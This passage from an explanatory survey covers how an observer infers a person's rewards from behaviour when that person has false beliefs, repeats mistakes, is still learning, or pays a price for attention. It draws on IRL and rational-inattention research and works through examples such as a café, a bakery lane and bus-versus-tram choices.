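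The first term favors values that make the person's actions probable. The second, weighted by a constant ρ, requires those values to follow from the known rewards and the believed dynamics. Each task has its own values, but all tasks share the same believed dynamics.

One task is rarely enough to learn a person's beliefs, because if they are always trying to reach the same target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain everything they do. Giving the person many targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that a person might confuse the effects of two buttons but not imagine effects that no button has. This helped when the person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere. They report that learning beliefs without known rewards is possible in principle but usually too difficult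 in practice.

The algorithm was tested on simulated people moving around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, so that the "left" button might move them down. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumed that these people knew their controls, failed to learn what they wanted. When it used the beliefs that the algorithm had learned, it learned accurate rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

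Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. From the players' unassisted games, the algorithm inferred that they behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this to build a system that helped the players. When someone pressed a button, the system inferred what the player expected to happen and took the action that would come closest to it in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84.

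This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. A player who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also look like one who believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The study with people tested only assistance, and the evidence that learned beliefs improve reward inference comes from the simulated grid.

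### Errors that repeat

An observer can sometimes see that someone keeps making the same mistake but not know why. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, even though route B is the shortest. A reasonable person would predict route A on the fifth day. But if the observer knows the rewards, the usual model still confidently predicts route B, because it treats each day's mistake as independent of the others.

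Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The demonstrator in this model draws a policy once and keeps to it, so each action helps the observer predict the next. After four days on route A, most of the probability lies on policies that favour it, whether the commuter has a false belief about route B or just a habit.

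They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The usual Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy version did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

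Laidlaw and Dragan knew the rewards in these tests and left reward inference to future work. They argue that if the usual model cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, an observer cannot rely on it to infer an unknown reward. Their version might help in the café example. Suppose, to simplify, that the person either always goes to the café or always goes to the pub, and that β multiplies the average reward per visit. For an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate, the first visit to the café multiplies the odds that the person prefers sandwiches by exp(5), or about 148. The next 99 visits do not change the odds, because they follow from the same policy. Under the usual model, all 100 visits would multiply the odds by exp(500). An observer using Laidlaw and Dragan's version still reaches the wrong conclusion, but a single contrary piece of evidence, such as the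 person choosing noodles at a buffet, would cancel it.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from errors

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer sees the policy and wants to recover the reward function and the planner.

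Their first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. The table shows six explanations of someone who always goes to the café.

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Noodles | Pick the best option, with the menus backwards |
| Sandwiches | Pick the best option, knowing the menus |
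| Sandwiches | Pick the worst option, with the menus backwards |
| Nothing in particular | Go to the café whatever they want |
| To go to the café | Pick the best immediate action |
| To avoid the café | Pick the worst immediate action |

Observing the person in more environments can resolve ambiguities such as potential shaping, but it would not determine which explanation is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and each of the last three explanations can be extended to fit all of that behavior. The observer never sees what the planner would do with a different reward, because the person has only one.

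This ignorance could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever an assistant does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out contrived explanations, such as "goes to the café whatever they want", by preferring simple ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any reward and planner that fit the behaviour can be combined to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last three explanations in the table come within a few lines of code of this minimum, because each consists of the behaviour plus a trivial rule. A sensible explanation has to describe the person's real wants and real biases separately,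 which takes more information. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the first and third rows, adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the observer can't even use simplicity to determine whether the person is seeking noodles or avoiding them.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out a gap in the argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They assume that no reasonable language has this property, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language, and they call these results "semi-formal". The first theorem does not depend on any of this.

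### Assumptions and evidence that could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They also think that suitable assumptions exist, because people could not agree as often as they do about when someone else is being irrational without sharing some of them. As a small example of such agreement, the judges in the study by Evans and colleagues largely agreed that the walker might have thought the noodle shop was open.

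Even simple evidence about beliefs depends on such an assumption. If the person at the café takes noodles from a buffet where both dishes are visible, false beliefs about menus cannot explain the choice, but the observer still has to assume that people tend to take what they like when they can see it. To learn from the errand for a friend, the observer has to assume that the person is really trying to bring back noodles and that they use the same beliefs when getting their own lunch. Nearly everyone would accept these assumptions, and they are enough to rule out all but the first row of the table.

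Questions can also be worded so that false beliefs don't affect the answer. The answer to "noodles or a sandwich?" depends only on what the person wants, whereas the answer to "café or pub?" also depends on what they believe. Showing people complete trajectories to compare, as Merker and colleagues do with a robot arm, has a similar advantage because people can see what the robot would do. It works less well when the important consequences come later. Someone comparing two medicines can see the pills but not whether they will work, so an observer who learns that they prefer the blue one learns mostly about their beliefs.

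Researchers could learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning how a person plans and what their reward is in separate steps. Skalse and Abate write that Shah's team found significant practical difficulties, and Hong and colleagues report the team's conclusion that biases are hard to learn without prior knowledge of what they are like. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives one reason to expect this. An observer can use data with known rewards to learn how people plan for those rewards, but to apply the findings to other rewards, the observer must assume that people plan for them in the same way.

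## Demonstrators who are still learning or short of attention

The person at the café was wrong about both menus and never found out. Other people know they are unsure whether they like something, and try it partly to find out. An observer who models choices using the exponential of reward can mistake such a trial for a settled preference, because the formula leaves out what the person has yet to learn.

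### The probability that an action is best

With rewards of −3 for the bus and −4 for the tram, the bus is certainly better. The probability that an action is optimal is strictly between 0 and 1 only for someone who is unsure of the rewards, and it then depends on what they know. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a small example to show how far exp(reward) can be from that probability.

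In one version, a canteen offers the same ten dishes every day. One is worth 1 and eight are worth 0.999. The tenth is new, and is worth either 2 or −2 with equal probability. The new dish and the dish worth 1 each have a 50% chance of being the best, and the other eight have no chance.

The exponential model uses the expected reward, which is 0 for the new dish. At a temperature of 1, the new dish has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of about 2.72. The model predicts that the diner picks the new dish 4% of the time and one of the eight dishes that cannot be best 85% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 makes the diner choose more carefully, but it also reduces the new dish's share to 0.07%, so the diner takes longer to find out about it.

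O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by the average total reward each loses relative to always eating the best dish. The best possible method tries the new dish on the first day, so it loses 3 if the dish is bad and 1.5 on average. *Thompson sampling* draws a possible world according to its probability, acts as if that world were the true one, and loses 2 on average. *Soft Q-learning* chooses by the soft Q of the maximum causal entropy model, and its loss grows at least in proportion to the number of dishes.

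Their fix is *K-learning*, which averages the exponential over everything the diner thinks possible, instead of taking the exponential of the average. The new dish's weight becomes (exp(2) + exp(−2))/2, or 3.76, and its share rises to 13%. At a temperature of 1/3, its share is 53%. The same formula made the driver in the earlier example gamble on the bridge. Favoring uncertain options is useful here because eating the dish removes the uncertainty. However, a similar rule did worse than never exploring in Piray's simulations.

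O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that algorithms based on exp(reward) often perform very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. They accept the "probabilities" as dummy variables in a calculation and object only to treating them as the probability of being optimal. Ma and Lee (2025) keep exp(reward) in *EUBRL* and add the missing uncertainty. Their algorithm replaces part of an action's estimated reward with a measure of how little the agent knows about it, and the replaced part shrinks as the agent learns.

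### A walk to an unknown bakery

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, define optimality as an event. A state and action are optimal at a given step if the best policy would reach that state at that step and then take that action. Someone who doesn't know which policy is best can still assign this event an ordinary probability, based on what they know.

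Their main example is a chain of states with an unknown reward at the end. Suppose a newcomer to a town hears of a bakery at the end of a long lane, and visiting it is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to them. The lane has ten stretches, with a penalty of 0.01 for walking each one, and before each stretch the newcomer can go home without penalty. Walking all the way is best if the bakery is good and staying at home is best if it is bad, so turning back partway is never best.

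| How the newcomer decides | Chance of walking the first stretch | Chance of walking each later stretch | Average outings before reaching the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Soft Q-learning | 50% | 50% | About 1,000 |
| Probability that the action is best, drawn afresh at each corner | 50% | 50% | About 1,000 |
| Probability that the state and action are both optimal | 50% | 100% | 2 |
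| Thompson sampling | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| VAPOR | 100% | 100% | 1 |

In soft Q-learning, the bakery's expected reward is 0 and walking carries almost no penalty, so going on and going home look about equally good at every corner, and the newcomer in effect tosses a coin. Reaching the bakery then takes ten lucky tosses in a row, and each extra stretch doubles the number of outings needed. A newcomer who knows the correct probability that the bakery is good, 50%, does no better if they draw again at each corner whether to believe it is good. Under Tarbouriech and colleagues' definition, a newcomer who has set out and is still following the best plan must be in the world where the bakery is good, so they should keep going.

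The exponential count for soft Q-learning assumes that someone who has gone home still has as many meaningless choices as someone who walks on. If only one action is available at home, the path formula gives the eleven possible outings nearly equal weight, and the newcomer reaches the bakery about once in eleven. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the even split either way. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested a grid version called DeepSea, where every square has two moves, so the assumption holds. Soft Q-learning became impractical as the grid grew, while Thompson sampling and K-learning still performed well.

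The exact probability of optimality is usually too hard to compute, so VAPOR approximates it. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and gives every state and action its own temperature:

temperature = σ / √(−2 log p)

where σ measures the uncertainty about the reward and p is the approximate probability that the state and action are optimal. An action whose reward the agent knows exactly has a temperature of zero. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version reached the best score of a standard agent in about half as many frames. A learner of this kind becomes less random as it gains knowledge, and at different rates for different actions, whereas an observer who uses the exponential model usually assumes one fixed temperature.

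### Mistaking curiosity for a liking

Neither paper covers what an observer would infer from the walk, so the following is a derivation. Suppose the observer watches 100 newcomers on their first day, and 95 walk to the bakery. The observer assumes a temperature of 1, knows that the newcomers expect the bakery to be worth 0 on average, and wants to find w, the reward for walking one stretch. The only options are walking all the way and staying at home, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

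The log-odds of walking are log(95/5), or 2.94, and in the model they equal 10w. The observer therefore infers that w is +0.29 and that the newcomers enjoy walking, when each stretch actually has a reward of −0.01 for them. Assuming a different temperature would rescale the estimate but could not make it negative. An assistant acting on this estimate would send the newcomers home by the longest route.

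The model leaves out the value of what a person learns by trying something. A newcomer who will live in the town for 100 days gains 90 in total if the bakery is good and they go every day, and loses 1.1 if it is bad and they go once. The first walk is therefore worth 44 on average, even to someone who doesn't enjoy walking. An observer could include this by applying the softmax to a Q that includes the future value of what the person learns. But the state would then have to include everything the person knows, and O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

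The observer learns more from the second day. Newcomers who really gained 0.29 per stretch would go back even to a bad bakery, because the walk would add 2.9 and the bakery would subtract only 1, whereas those who were curious go back only if they liked the bread. This correction comes quickly for bakeries but takes years for choices such as moving abroad.

### Inferring preferences from someone who is learning

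Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied an observer that models the demonstrator's learning directly. For each possible reward function, the observer works out how a learner with those rewards would have updated after each outcome, predicts the learner's choices, and compares them with the demonstrator's actual choices.

Watching a learner can reveal more than watching an expert. In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If each button in fact gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this presses at random and reveals nothing about their preferences. A learner who doesn't know this and gets an apple from the left button tends to press left again if they prefer apples and to switch if they prefer bananas.

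Watching a learner can even resolve the ambiguity of potential shaping. Giles and Chan built four reward functions that give a Boltzmann-rational expert exactly the same policy, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of expert demonstrations. After watching 500 attempts by a learner with a β of 5, the observer was almost certain of the right one. This works because the learner's estimates all start at zero. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state doesn't affect an expert, but it makes the first action a learner tries look much better than the untried ones. The size of the rewards remains hidden, as it does with an expert.

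Ignoring the demonstrator's learning made reward inference much worse. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer that watched 181 attempts by a learner but assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad. Assuming a somewhat wrong learning rule for a demonstrator that was learning mattered much less. In one case, the true reward still got a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of rules. Under the fixed-policy assumption, the earliest attempts misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. All these results come from simulations, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn as their model assumes.

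*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what an observer can infer from a learner's actions without seeing the rewards. It begins with a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. An observer who guesses that the learner's latest action is the best one will do nearly as well as the learner, but can't reliably recover the rewards. For example, someone who orders tea every day may care only about tea or may like all drinks equally, and has no regret in either case.

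The observer can recover more from a *Boltzmann learner*, who chooses by a softmax over their current estimates while those estimates approach the truth. Let f(t) be a limit on the sum of the learner's errors over the first t steps. The observer computes each action's share of past choices, takes the logarithm, multiplies by the temperature α, and subtracts the average over actions. With probability 1 − δ, the error of the inferred rewards after t steps is at most

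(1/κ) × [2α √(2 log(2|A|T/δ)/t) + f(t)/t]

where |A| is the number of actions, T is the total number of steps observed after the first, and κ is the lowest probability of any action, either in the record or in the learner's final policy. The square root is the ordinary error from limited data. The last term comes from the learner's own early mistakes, which stay in the record but count for less as it grows.

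Suppose the commuter thinks the bus and tram are equally good for their first 20 evenings in town, and afterwards knows that the bus is better by 1. At a temperature of 1, the gap inferred from the expected record is 0 after 20 evenings, 0.78 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. An observer who knew when the learning had ended could avoid the error by discarding the first 20 evenings.

These guarantees require the learner's estimates to become accurate for every action. The person at the café does not meet this condition, because they never visit the pub and so never correct their belief about it. The temperature must also stay fixed and known. If practice lowers the commuter's temperature from 2 to 0.5, their share of evenings by bus rises from 62% to 88%, and an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 throughout will think the preference has grown from 0.5 to 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge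 that a Boltzmann learner eventually has to know every value exactly, which people rarely do.

### Attention at a price

People also make mistakes because checking the facts takes effort. The economic theory of *rational inattention* builds on this idea and provides the best argument for the exponential formula. In this theory, a person decides how much to find out, and about what, by weighing the benefit of better choices against the effort of paying attention. Matějka and McKay show in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that the resulting choices follow a softmax.

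Let v(a) be the true payoff of action a, p(a | v) the probability of choosing it when the payoffs are v, and p(a) the average of that probability over all the payoffs the person considers possible beforehand. Information costs λ per unit, measured by how much it reduces the entropy of the person's beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they must ask. Learning two different things that lead to the same action would waste effort, so the choice probabilities alone determine how much information the person buys. The person maximises the average of

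Σ p(a | v) × [v(a) − λ log(p(a | v)/p(a))]

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. The expression in square brackets must then be equal for all the actions that the person ever takes, which gives

p(a | v) = p(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ p(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

where the sum runs over the available actions b. If all the actions look alike beforehand, the weights p(a) are equal and cancel. The result is the ordinary softmax, with the price of attention as the temperature.

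A traveller in an unfamiliar city must choose between the bus and the tram. One is better by 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. With a penalty of 1 per nat of information gathered, the traveller takes the better one 73% of the time. Checking this much incurs a penalty of 0.11 and raises the expected payoff, before the penalty, by 0.23 compared with guessing. The percentages are the same as the commuter's, but the traveller's errors come entirely from mistaken beliefs, since they always take whichever vehicle looks better after checking.

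In models of limited attention, the penalty on information acts as a temperature, and it is no easier to separate from the size of the rewards than any other temperature. Matějka and McKay note that scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering this penalty.

Prior weights can also mislead the observer. If the traveller thinks beforehand that the bus has a 60% chance of being better, the weights become 72% for the bus and 28% for the tram. The traveller then takes the bus on 87% of the days when it is better (bus days), but takes the tram on only 52% of the days when it is better (tram days). An observer who assumes equal weights infers a gap of 1.93 on bus days and 0.07 on tram days, although both are 1. The average of the two estimates is correct, so an observer who sees both kinds of day can recover the true gap. But when checking takes this much effort, a traveller who is more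 than 73% sure beforehand doesn't check at all and takes the same vehicle every day.

*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) reaches a similar formula by penalising the person for departing from their default behaviour. It assumes that utilities are real numbers, that utilities add up over joint events, and that more probable events have higher utility. An event's utility must then equal α log p plus a constant, where p is the event's probability. The last assumption takes for granted what an observer of people wants to find out. For example, the person at the café eats a sandwich every day but doesn't prefer sandwiches.

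Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite later work by Ortega and Braun to justify the Boltzmann policy in IRL as the best one for someone who starts out indifferent between the options and has limited energy to investigate them. They also describe a case that the usual model misses, in which someone who has to cross a city takes a taxi instead of walking, without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer should not conclude from this choice that the person enjoys taxis.

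### Changes that separate the explanations

The table assumes the bus is better by 1 and the traveller takes it 73% of the time. Several explanations fit that record, but they lead to different predictions about what happens next. "Private rewards" are the rain and friends that the observer cannot see. "Best guess" describes a learner who takes whatever seems better on the evidence so far.

| Change | Slips in choosing | Private rewards | Costly attention | Best guess |
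|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap doubles | 88% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Someone explains the options for free | 73% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| A second, identical tram opens | 58% | 58% | 73% | 73% |
| The traveller repeats the choice and the facts stay the same | 73% | 73% | Rises | Rises |

Doubling the stakes distinguishes people who can look more carefully from people who can only act on what they already know. Giving people free information and practice distinguishes limited attention from slips, which doubling the stakes does not. If the traveller still takes the tram on 27% of evenings after a clear explanation, ignorance cannot be the reason. To separate slips from private rewards, the observer could offer the traveller a chance to change vehicles. The traveller would accept after a slip but refuse if a friend were on the tram.

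The duplicate tram is a version of what economists now call the red-bus blue-bus problem, an objection to the softmax that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the two trams are the same treats them as one option. The prediction of 58% for private rewards assumes that each tram has a separate one. If the friend could be on either tram, the share stays at 73%.

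Costly attention can also make an existing option more popular when a new one appears, which no model with private rewards and fixed attention allows. Matějka and McKay prove this in general. For example, a traveller can take a train worth 0.5, or a bus worth 0 if there are roadworks and 1 if there are none. Roadworks are 70% likely and attention costs 1. Checking isn't worthwhile, so the traveller always takes the train. A third option then appears, a day's work at the roadworks, worth 10 if they are happening and −10 if not. The traveller now has a good reason to check, and takes the bus whenever there are no roadworks, on about 30% of days. An observer using the softmax would think the bus had become more attractive.

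### What the experiments found

Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people adjust their attention in this way. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) developed a test that covers any optimal way of acquiring information, whatever its cost, and found that people do adjust in simple cases. They also proved that choices reveal the costs of attention only within limits. In a draft of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) report that people respond to incentives in ways that contradict private-reward models with fixed attention.

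The evidence supports the exponential formula itself less well. The formula depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy, but Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, found that people's mistakes respond less to incentives than this cost implies. In the published version of their paper, Dean and Neligh (2023) also reject a cost proportional to entropy. A more general cost fits their data best, one that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some situations harder to tell apart than others.

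Both departures would distort inferred rewards. Suppose that doubling the reward gap between bus and tram raises the share of correct choices from 73% to only 80%, rather than the 88% the softmax predicts. An observer who assumes a fixed temperature would infer that the gap had grown by only 39%, and would underestimate preferences most where the stakes are highest. If one pair of options is harder to compare than another, the observer would wrongly attribute the extra errors to a weaker preference between those options.

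An observer studying someone's own values cannot set the incentives as easily as the researchers did in these experiments. Matějka and McKay give a test of the formula that doesn't require knowing the payoffs or prior beliefs. Suppose someone chooses among three boxes whose contents change from day to day. If the contents of boxes 2 and 3 are the same on two days, the ratio between their probabilities of being chosen must also be the same, whatever is in box 1. If boxes 1 and 2 hold identical things, the ratio between their probabilities must not depend on whether those things are mugs or pens. Provided that the person sometimes chooses each box, their behaviour fits the formula exactly when it follows both rules. Someone who combines a habit with random slips would also pass, so passing doesn't show why the formula fits. If the person passes, the observer can calculate the prior weights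 and the payoffs divided by the model's parameter for how hard it is to gather information.
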